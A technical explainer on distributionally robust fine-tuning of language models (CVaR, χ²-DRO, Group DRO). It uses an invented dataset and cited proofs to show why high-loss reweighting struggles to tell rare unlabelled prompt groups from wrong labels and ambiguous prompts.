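# Protecting rare groups of prompts in fine-tuning when nobody has labelled the groups

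## The problem: a high loss does not say why the model fails

Fine-tuning turns a general language model, already trained on a large body of text, into an assistant or a specialist. Developers train the model further on a smaller set of prompts with responses or human judgements attached. They usually guide this training by the model's average performance over the whole set, so the model can do well overall and still fail on a small cluster of prompts, such as questions about one drug interaction or requests in one dialect. Developers cannot check performance on a cluster that nobody has identified.

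Three families of training methods try to protect such clusters without a list of them. The first minimizes the average loss on the worst fraction of the examples, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The second gives extra weight to examples with a high loss, and the third lets an algorithm divide the data into groups. All three treat a high loss as a sign of a neglected group. But a model can have a high loss on an example for other reasons, such as a wrong answer in the training data.

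### Loss and reward for a single prompt

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a response that someone wrote or chose. The loss on a demonstration is the negative log-likelihood of the response, so it is higher when the model gives the response a lower probability. Training minimizes the average loss over all the demonstrations, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. A loss of 0.2 per token (a word or piece of a word) means that the model typically gives the demonstrated next token a probability of about 82%. The probability falls to about 14% at a loss of 2.0 and 5% at 3.0.

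Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two steps after SFT. First, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response. Then the language model learns to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for both steps. The second step has no demonstrated response to imitate, so the counterpart of a high loss on a prompt is a low reward for a response the model itself wrote. An annotator's mistake affects this reward indirectly, through the reward model.

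Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

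where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a scaling constant. At the start the two models are the same and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss on a pair rises above that when training has moved the model towards the rejected response. If the annotator mixed up the two responses, a high loss is a sign that the model is right.

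### What the average hides

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM): it looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\ell(\theta; x_1, y_1) + \ell(\theta; x_2, y_2) + \dots + \ell(\theta; x_n, y_n)}{n}.$$

A group, or subpopulation, is a subset of prompts that share a property and on which a developer could measure performance separately. One example, from *RobustDebias* (2026), is sentences that contain gendered language or religious terms. The same paper describes ERM as the usual objective for large language models. The worst-group loss is the average loss on the group where the model does worst. Label noise means wrong training targets, such as a mislabelled comment, a bad demonstration or a reversed preference.

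The running example is an invented dataset of 100,000 prompt-response pairs. Of these, 500 form a hidden cluster, a rare group that nobody has labelled. Their demonstrations are correct, but the model has a loss of 2.0 on each. Another 3,000 pairs, scattered over the rest of the data, have wrong labels and a loss of 3.0 each. The remaining 96,500 pairs have a loss of 0.2 each.

The average loss is 0.293, and the hidden cluster accounts for only 3.4% of the total loss. If a developer repaired the cluster completely, so that its loss fell to 0.2 as well, the average would fall only to 0.284, a change that is easy to attribute to chance. If the model instead memorized the 3,000 wrong labels equally well, the average would drop by 0.084, about nine times as much, so judged by the average alone, learning the errors is a better use of training than repairing the cluster.

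Researchers have found gaps of this kind in real data with group labels. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks by ERM on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the answer. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, it must identify hair colour, which correlates with gender in the photographs. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions.

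| Dataset | Training examples | In the smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Such a gap can also widen by itself. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a feedback loop in which users whom a model serves badly tend to leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the retrained model is even worse for those of them who stay.

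### Group DRO: the remedy when the groups are known

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average by the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a permitted set. One can picture a game in which an adversary chooses the weights to make the loss as large as possible and the model then adapts. Group DRO, the version that Sagawa and colleagues studied, lets the adversary weight whole groups only. A weighted average of group losses is largest when all the weight sits on the worst group, so the objective becomes the maximum over groups of the group's mean loss:

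$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

with $g_i$ the group of example $i$ and $n_g$ the size of group $g$. For preference data, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, put the DPO loss in the place of $\ell$.

If someone had labelled the hidden cluster in the invented dataset, Group DRO would compare a mean loss of 2.0 on the cluster with 0.284 on everything else, and would put all the weight on the cluster. The pairs with wrong labels would do little harm, because their losses would be averaged with those of the other 96,500 pairs in their group. Without group labels, this averaging is lost. When single pairs are sorted from highest loss to lowest, the 3,000 pairs with wrong labels come first, and the hidden cluster starts at place 3,001.

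Knowing the groups does not solve everything. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if label noise is concentrated in one group, the model either overfits that noise or never brings the group's loss down to the level of the others. A large network can also fit its training data almost perfectly, and then no group has a high training loss for the adversary to find. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on MultiNLI. When they trained the language model BERT to convergence, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%, hardly better than ERM. When they stopped training early, it reached 77.7%, against 66.0% for ERM, but lost 1.4 points of average accuracy.

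Most fine-tuning data lack the group labels that this needs. Sometimes the developer did not foresee the failure and so had no reason to record the property behind it. Hashimoto and colleagues add that, in speech recognition and translation, labels can be missing because operators do not ask users for sensitive information or cannot tell in advance which groups need protection. Labelling the data afterwards takes a lot of work, since each candidate property needs its own pass through the data. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from the invented dataset would contain only about five from the cluster.

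The relevant property may also be one that nobody would think to write down. Topics and tasks are easy to list, but a group of prompts whose phrasing leads to worse answers has no obvious name. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) reports that equivalent questions can get answers of different quality depending on how the user phrases them.

### Four causes of a high loss

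Without group labels the developer is left with the loss of each example, and at least four different situations can push it up.

The first cause is an underserved group, which the methods are meant to find. The targets are correct and the model can learn them, but either the group has too few examples to change the average loss much, or a shortcut that works elsewhere fails on it. Giving the group more weight is the right response.

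A wrong label also produces a high loss, and giving that example more weight teaches the model the error. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, corrupted some labels on purpose and found that selecting examples by high loss picked overwhelmingly corrupted ones. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, found the same pattern in current language models. They replaced 20% of the responses in fine-tuning data with responses to other prompts, and report that corrupted examples made up 43.6% of those with the highest losses. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's main set-up, where the selector keeps half of each batch and the share could not exceed 40%. It is safer to read the result as roughly double the base rate.

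A prompt can also have a high loss because it has many acceptable answers. Suppose five one-token answers are equally good and the model spreads its probability evenly over them. Its loss on whichever answer the dataset contains is $\log 5$, about 1.6, although the model has made no mistake. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) notes that uncertainty among valid answers remains even with perfect knowledge of the world. Training harder on such a prompt is also harmful. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) proves that, when a model scores a list of candidate answers, each training step on a single reference answer lowers the scores of the other valid ones.

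These prompts need not be rare. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysian participants to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority approval. The prompts were deliberately value-laden, so the share is probably lower in ordinary fine-tuning data. Still, even the question of what year Malaysia became independent has two defensible answers, 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia.

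Finally, the model may not have learned the example yet. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks the preference pairs of a public dataset by validation loss, and its case studies from around the 60th percentile have correct labels but call for complex skills. Such examples may need longer training or a larger model. They may have no property in common, though, and then there is no group to give more weight to. The distinction between these examples and an underserved group is not sharp, because the model has not learned the rare group either, but continuing ordinary training would still leave the rare group poorly learned.

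Giving a group more weight is the right response only when its high loss comes from being underserved, and how often that is the cause depends on the data. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) examines "impossible" training examples, those on which the model's confidence in the given label stays at or below 25%. In two of its datasets, SNLI and WANLI, these examples tended to have label errors or no clear answer. In the third, ANLI, they had fewer such faults, and the paper suggests they may require harder kinds of inference. A method tuned on ANLI could therefore seem to find hard cases, but find mislabelled or ambiguous examples when applied to SNLI.

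More elaborate measures of difficulty have the same problem. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) records how deep in a network the prediction for an example settles, but corrupted images and members of rare sub-classes can get the same reading. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) did better in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They trained a network on one half of the data, continued on the other half, and watched which of the earlier examples it forgot. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. With 10% of the labels wrong in an image dataset, the time to forgetting ranked a mislabelled example above a correct one 94% of the time, against 58% to 90% for measures from the first round of training. But it had little relation to how common an example's group was, so it can help remove noise without identifying the hidden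 cluster.

Filtering out noise can also remove the cluster. Mindermann and colleagues train a small model on held-out data and subtract its loss from that of the main model. Neither model can predict a wrong label, so the difference is small and the method drops the example. But held-out data contain few examples of a rare group. If the small model also has a loss of 2.0 on the invented cluster, the difference is zero and the method drops the cluster along with the errors. Mindermann and colleagues want a low average loss on test data, so for them ignoring unusual examples is an advantage. Chen and colleagues favour examples that agree with the rest of the batch, and they warn that their method may reduce the weight of minority dialects and uncommon viewpoints. When they pooled four training sets, it gave too little weight to the smallest, which made up 5% of the data.

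### Rare prompts, rare responses and disagreement

Protecting a hidden cluster means protecting rare prompts. Two other goals have similar names and involve similar mathematics, so people can easily mistake progress on one for progress on another.

Consider one model that answers every prompt badly once in 200 attempts, and another that answers one prompt in 200 badly every time. Both give bad answers at a rate of 0.5%, but only the second has a hidden cluster. The objective in Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, addresses the first model. For each prompt it takes the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled responses, and then averages over prompts in the ordinary way:

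$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big],$$

where $Y$ is a response sampled from the model $\pi$ and $G$ is the reward less the penalty for drift. The worst case is taken over responses only. A cluster with 0.5% of the prompts keeps 0.5% of the weight, as in ERM. Liu and colleagues attribute this per-prompt objective to Chaudhary and colleagues too, but the algorithm in the earlier paper ranks whole episodes, prompt and response together, within a batch and trains on the lowest-scoring ones. It therefore mixes bad luck in sampling with prompts that are hard every time.

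Disagreement among annotators is a separate problem, since it can arise even on the most common prompts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one preference dataset and 24% in another. Most came from differences in taste or from vague prompts, and annotator error was a minor cause. Ramesh and colleagues apply the Group DRO formula to this problem by letting each $g$ stand for a population of annotators. The formula protects a minority's opinion if the groups are people and a neglected subject if the groups are topics, and their paper allows for both.

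*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) more carefully separates three levels at which DPO data can change between training and use: the mix of groups, the prompts within a group, and the preferences for a given pair of responses. The method has a separate setting for each level, but the setting for preferences covers both noisy feedback and genuine disagreement, and the groups must be labelled from the start.

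## Proofs about worst-fraction training: what it guarantees and what it cannot know

When nobody has labelled the groups, the adversary in DRO can only weight single examples. Without a limit, it would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss, so CVaR caps each example's weight at a fixed multiple of its ordinary weight. This cap alone guarantees that the objective is at least as large as the mean loss of every group above a certain size, including groups that nobody has thought of. Other proofs are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a hidden cluster, because they cover cases where the weights make no difference to the trained model and cases where the data are not enough to identify the neglected group.

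### Three forms of one objective

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ of $n$, and let $\alpha$ be a fraction such that $\alpha n$ is a whole number. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean loss of the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the average that ERM minimizes, and at $\alpha = 1/n$ it is the highest loss.

The second form describes the adversary:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\;\; \sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1.$$

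An example's ordinary weight is $1/n$, so the cap is $1/\alpha$ times that. The adversary does best by giving the full cap to the example with the highest loss, then to the next, and so on. The weight runs out after $\alpha n$ examples, so the weighted loss is again the mean loss over the worst fraction.

The third form replaces the weights by a threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\; \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \Big\},$$

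where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For any permitted weights and any $\eta$,

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i = \eta + \sum_i w_i(\ell_i - \eta) \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ ,$$

so the threshold form is never smaller than the adversary's. The two sides meet when $\eta$ is the lowest loss within the worst fraction. This form is convenient for training because it is an ordinary sum over examples, in which only those with a loss above $\eta$ affect the gradient.

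Training can take much more computation when $\alpha$ is small. It proceeds in random batches, and the simplest method takes the CVaR of each batch. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove for convex losses that with batches of size $m$ the batch CVaR falls short of the true CVaR by at most the order of $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that samples examples at random needs on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. ERM needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of 200 at $\alpha = 0.005$. But when they trained linear models on digits and photographs, the batch error was negligible even with ten examples per batch.

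### A bound for every group above a certain size

Take any group $g$ that makes up a share $p$ of the data, with $p \ge \alpha$. Give each of its $pn$ members the weight $1/(pn)$ and everything else zero. These weights sum to 1 and stay within the cap, since $1/(pn) \le 1/(\alpha n)$, so the adversary could have chosen them. The weighted loss is then the group's mean loss, and the maximum over all permitted weights cannot be lower:

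$$\frac{1}{pn}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) \qquad \text{for every group of share } p \ge \alpha.$$

The argument doesn't depend on which group is chosen, so the bound holds for all such groups at once. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives the version for a whole population. There, CVaR is the highest expected loss of any mixture component that could make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data distribution.

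The guarantee weakens for a group whose share $p$ is smaller than $\alpha$. If losses cannot be negative, the adversary can still give each member the maximum weight, which puts $p/\alpha$ of the total weight on the group, so the group's mean loss is at most $\alpha/p$ times the CVaR. A developer who wants the full guarantee must set $\alpha$ no higher than the share of the smallest group that matters, but nobody knows that share for a hidden cluster. Duchi and Namkoong treat the choice of robustness level as an open problem and offer two rules of thumb. One is to split the training data by the value of the target and judge candidate models on the worst part. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation already known to do badly.

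The bound also concerns losses on the training data, so, like Group DRO, it offers little once a network has memorized them.

### The χ² version

Hashimoto and colleagues limit the adversary differently. They cap the total spread of the weights instead of each weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (n w_i - 1)^2 \le r .$$

The left side is the χ² divergence between the weighted and the original data. Hashimoto and colleagues show that for a group of share $p$, up to one half, the radius $r = (1/p - 1)^2$ is large enough for the worst-case loss to bound the group's loss. For rare groups it is much larger than necessary. Uniform weights on the group have a divergence of exactly

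$$p\Big(\frac1p - 1\Big)^2 + (1-p) = \frac1p - 1,$$

so a radius of $1/p - 1$ would do. For the hidden cluster, with $p = 0.005$, that is 199, against 39,601 by their formula.

At the smaller radius the χ² adversary can still choose any weights that CVaR at level $p$ permits, and some others besides, so its bound is never tighter. Hashimoto and colleagues preferred it because it is easy to optimize and did better in their tests than similar limits. It too has a threshold form:

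$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\frac1n \sum_i (\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2} \Big\}.$$

Examples below the threshold get no weight, as with CVaR, but those above it are weighted in proportion to how far above it they lie. The convention for the radius varies across papers. Duchi and Namkoong, and Levy and colleagues, put a factor of ½ in front of the divergence, so the same set of weights has half the radius it would have without that factor.

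### Where the weight goes in the invented dataset

In the invented dataset, the 3,000 wrong labels have a loss of 3.0, so they rank above the 500 pairs in the hidden cluster, which have a loss of 2.0. The cluster's share is 0.005, so following the guarantee means setting $\alpha = 0.005$.

| α | Pairs in the worst fraction | CVaR | Weight on wrong labels | Weight on hidden cluster | Guarantee covers the cluster |
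|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 500 | 3.00 | 100% | 0% | yes |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 3.00 | 100% | 0% | no |
| 0.035 | 3,500 | 2.86 | 85.7% | 14.3% | no |
| 0.10 | 10,000 | 1.13 | 30% | 5% | no |
| 1 (ERM) | 100,000 | 0.293 | 3% | 0.5% | no |

At $\alpha = 0.005$ the guarantee holds, since the cluster's loss of 2.0 is below the objective of 3.0. But the cluster gets no weight, so the objective would stay at 3.0 even if a developer repaired the cluster completely. At $\alpha = 0.035$ the cluster gets one seventh of the weight, almost 29 times its share under ERM, but the full guarantee no longer applies to it. At $\alpha = 0.10$ the inequality itself fails, because the cluster's loss of 2.0 is above the CVaR of 1.13.

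One seventh of the total weight is also the most the cluster can get under any rule that never gives a lower-loss example more weight than a higher-loss one. The 3,000 wrong labels have higher losses than the 500 cluster pairs, so each weighs at least as much as a cluster pair, and the cluster's share is at most 500/3,500. The χ² adversary gives the cluster less than this because it gives more weight to higher losses even above the threshold. The cluster's share is at most 9.7% at any radius, and it is zero at any radius above about 32.

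Even at the most favourable level, $\alpha = 0.035$, memorizing the wrong labels lowers the CVaR objective more than repairing the cluster does. Repairing the cluster lowers it from 2.86 to 2.60, while memorizing the wrong labels instead lowers it from 2.86 to 0.46. The second gain is about nine times the first, the same ratio as under ERM, since CVaR increases the weight of both problems relative to the ordinary pairs by the same factor.

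Training in batches gives the cluster a little more weight than exact CVaR would, because some batches contain no wrong labels. At $\alpha = 0.005$ and 64 pairs per batch, the cap is so loose that all the weight goes to the single worst pair. That pair has a wrong label in 86% of batches and comes from the cluster in 4%.

The losses also change during training. If the model memorizes the wrong labels until their loss falls below 2.0, the cluster then ranks highest by loss and gets the weight after all. This may never happen if the run is short or the model is too small to memorize the wrong labels.

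### Bounding a group's loss without finding the group

The guarantee covers every sufficiently large group because it covers every set of that size, including sets whose members have nothing in common, such as five hundred unrelated labelling mistakes. The objective bounds the loss of the worst set, so a low value would mean that the hidden cluster's loss is low too. But we can't tell from a high value whether the worst set is a neglected topic or a collection of errors.

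Hashimoto and colleagues say their bound is tight when members of a group have similar losses and the groups differ from one another. It is loose when a group that does well on average has a small tail of very high losses, because training then focuses on the tail of a group that needs no help. The wrong labels in the invented dataset form such a tail. They concede that high-loss outliers "can easily resemble a minority group", and leave open whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

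Worst-fraction training can protect an unlabelled group when the data suit it. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, without using the dialect labels. Crowd workers retyped tweets with the predictors' help and rated their satisfaction, and the researchers used the ratings to simulate how many users would stay. For the African-American English tweets, worst-fraction training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and simulated retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the other dialect.

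Duchi and Namkoong give a cleaner example, which estimates one number from a mixture of populations with different means and equal noise. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the CVaR estimate approaches the point that minimizes the largest distance to any population's mean, as if the groups had been labelled. If 99% of the data centre on 0 and 1% on 10, the ordinary average is 0.1, while the CVaR estimate tends to 5.

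But the theorem applies to any population in the mixture, including one made up of errors. Suppose another 1% of the data are recording errors that centre on −30. The CVaR estimate now tends to −10, which is 20 away from the small genuine group. The ordinary average is −0.2, only 10.2 away, so the robust estimate is worse for that group than the average is. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, for instance about how much of the data is contaminated.

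### When only right and wrong count

Many evaluations score an answer as simply right or wrong. This 0-1 loss leaves the adversary almost nothing to work with. If a model errs on a fraction $e$ of the examples, the worst fraction $\alpha$ consists of all the errors, topped up with correct answers if there is room, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big(\frac{e}{\alpha},\, 1\Big).$$

When the robust error is below 1, it is the average error on a different scale. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for χ² and related limits, the robust and ordinary objectives rank any two models in the same order as long as the robust error is below 1. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) give the formula for CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification*.

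Suppose model A errs on the whole hidden cluster and on 2,500 other prompts, and model B errs on 3,100 prompts, none of them in the cluster. At $\alpha = 0.05$ model A scores 0.60 and model B scores 0.62, so the robust measure ranks model A as better even though it fails on the entire cluster. At $\alpha = 0.005$ both score 1. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who uses such a score to choose training settings will pick those with the best average accuracy.

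Training normally uses a smooth loss, so this does not yet make robust training equivalent to ERM. One of two results from Hu and colleagues for smooth losses is that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training under the usual classification losses yields the same decisions as ERM: the most probable label for each input. This result is a weak objection to robust training in practice, because a hidden cluster is a problem when its examples are few or the model's capacity is limited.

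Their other result needs neither assumption. Any point where robust training of a model with a single numerical output converges is also a point where ordinary training with a "steeper" loss can converge. The gradient of the steeper loss on each example is the original gradient times a factor that never decreases as the loss grows. For CVaR the factor is zero below the threshold and $1/\alpha$ above it. Robust training can therefore be seen as ERM with a loss function that is more sensitive to outliers, rather than as a search for groups. Hu and colleagues conclude that this does more harm than good in classification.

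Their experiments mostly agree with the theorems. They merged the classes of four datasets into broader ones, kept the original classes as sub-categories, and measured the error of linear classifiers under the worst reweighting of those sub-categories. Robust training on single examples did worse than ERM on all four datasets, with an error of 60.1% against 52.1% in letter recognition. When the adversary had to give all members of a known sub-category the same weight, the letter recognition error fell to 43.0%. The theorems do not hold for an adversary restricted in this way, which is one reason to learn a partition when none is available.

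The equivalence under 0-1 loss also requires the model to always give the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong on the same example. Each one alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Picking one of the five at random for each input gives the same average accuracy, but the expected error on any example is at most 0.2, so the CVaR is also at most 0.2.

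This exception matters for language models because they usually sample their responses. Estimating each prompt's failure rate from repeated samples gives a CVaR at $\alpha = 0.005$ of 0.005 for the model that fails every prompt once in 200 attempts, and 1 for the model that always fails the same one prompt in 200. The theorem also doesn't apply to graded scores and token-level losses, because they can take more than two values, but using them brings back the sensitivity to outliers.

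### Long training can cancel the weights

A different objection concerns large models, which can fit all their training data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study every method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a step to reduce the weighted loss, including CVaR, χ²-DRO and Group DRO. Under certain conditions, all of these methods end at or near the model that ERM would produce.

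The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each training step moves the parameters along a weighted sum of the input vectors. Changing the weights changes the sum, but every step stays within the space that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point that these steps can reach fits all the data exactly. With a single input $(1,1)$, a target of 2 and a start at $(0,0)$, each step changes both parameters equally, so training can only end at $(1,1)$, and a larger weight only gets it there faster.

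Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Training with ERM, with fixed weights that balance the two digits, and with Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The theorems extend the result to wide fully connected networks with a squared loss, where the difference from ERM vanishes as the width grows. For linear classifiers with a logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the weights.

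Regularization can help only if the penalty is strong enough to leave a noticeable training loss. If a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting point but the training loss falls below some small $\varepsilon$, a wide network's predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the digit experiment, a weak penalty changed nothing, but one a hundred times as strong separated the three methods.

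Fine-tuning a language model often does not meet these conditions. The theorems assume a linear or very wide, fully connected network, and training that continues until the model fits the data. Most also assume that each example's weight settles at some positive value, but exact CVaR gives most examples a weight of zero at every step. Fine-tuning often stops after a few passes, well before the loss reaches zero. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) connects current fine-tuning practice to early stopping in transformer-based networks. When the data contain different answers to the same prompt, the loss cannot reach zero anyway. RLHF and DPO also keep the model near its starting point, although they penalize changes in its outputs, not its parameters.

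Weights can matter a great deal before training has converged. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Under the ordinary loss, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40, but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had improved on all four about evenly by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction depends on how many examples support it, and with a tenfold imbalance the rare distinction takes roughly three times as long. Suitable weights remove this delay without changing the endpoint.

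So the result of Zhai and colleagues is a reason to distrust gains that depend on the stopping time, but not a good reason to dismiss weighting in short fine-tuning runs. They also note that earlier comparisons on real applications found little improvement over ERM even with early stopping. Their result does not support weights based on loss either. Zhao and Thrampoulidis knew the class of every image and gave weight to the rare ones. In the invented dataset at $\alpha = 0.035$, CVaR multiplies the weights of both the hidden cluster and the wrong labels by almost 29, so stopping early would preserve the effect on both.

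Zhai and colleagues also draw a conclusion that favours fine-tuning in general. If the endpoint of training depends on the data and the starting point but not on how the examples are weighted, a better starting point helps more than a better weighting, and a pretrained model may provide that starting point.

### Different hidden groups, the same data

The limits so far apply to particular objectives and training procedures. The last group of proofs applies to any algorithm that sees only inputs and labels. These proofs come from research on *environments*, which are parts of a dataset that were collected under different conditions and then pooled. Each environment is therefore a hidden group. Researchers in this area want models that rely on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment and ignore features whose relation changes.

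*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Each input has two parts, A and B, and each part points to one of two labels. An environment is defined by how often each part points to the wrong label. The example has two environments of equal size. Part A is wrong 20% of the time in both, and part B is wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other.

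| Parts that point to the right label | Environment (0.2, 0.1) | Environment (0.2, 0.3) | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only A | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Only B | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The pooled data are identical to data from a single environment (0.2, 0.2), in which A and B are interchangeable. Someone who knew the environments would rely on A, which gives a worst-group error of 20% instead of 30%. But the environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2) produce the same pooled data, and for them B is the right choice. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must treat both cases alike, so it cannot identify the stable part in both, however much data it has.

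It can still hedge by tossing a coin whenever A and B disagree. Its worst-group error is then 25% in either case, which is lower than if it guessed wrong but higher than if the correct case were known. A method can therefore limit the damage to an unknown group without identifying the group.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the problem is general. Whenever some features have an unstable relation to the label, the same inputs and labels also fit another account in which different features are the stable ones. They also tested existing methods on two sets of coloured digits with the same pooled statistics. The stable feature is shape in CMNIST and colour in MCOLOR. The test data reverse most of the unstable relation.

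| Method | Knows the environments | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF: more weight on a first model's errors | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL: environments inferred from a first model | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM: features stable across environments | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL is built on the assumption that the first model relies on the unstable feature. That assumption is true on CMNIST, where EIIL gets excellent results, but on MCOLOR it leads EIIL to discard the right feature. Testing only on benchmarks like CMNIST would not have revealed this failure.

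Lin and colleagues then ask what extra information would be enough. Suppose each example comes with side information $Z$, such as a date or a location, and let the method divide the data by any function $\rho(Z)$. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once one knows $X$. Their method, ZIN, needs two conditions:

$$H(Y \mid X_{\text{stable}}, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_{\text{stable}}) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

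$$H(Y \mid X_k) - H(Y \mid X_k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for each unstable feature } X_k \text{ and some } \rho.$$

The first condition is that the side information adds nothing about the label once the stable features are known. The second is that the side information varies enough to expose each unstable feature in at least one division of the data. Under some technical assumptions, ZIN selects the right features if both conditions hold and selects wrong ones if either fails.

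Lin and colleagues show that dividing the data by label, by input and label together, or by a separate weight for each example can violate the first condition. An example's loss is a function of its input and label, so sorting examples by loss cannot replace side information.

How much $Z$ helps depends on what it contains. When the task was to recognize smiles in photographs, and smiling was misleadingly correlated with gender, ERM had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one auxiliary annotation, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Gender was not among the annotations. When the task was to classify land cover from satellite data, ERM reached 58.3% accuracy on a continent absent from training, while ZIN reached 62.5% with climate variables and 66.1% with location. The climate variables carry some direct information about land cover type, which breaks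 the first condition.

For fine-tuning data, the date of a prompt or the product it came from might serve as $Z$. In preference data, an annotator's identity is a more doubtful choice, because if annotators judge the same pair differently, their identity affects the label directly and the first condition fails. The identity could still help trace wrong labels.

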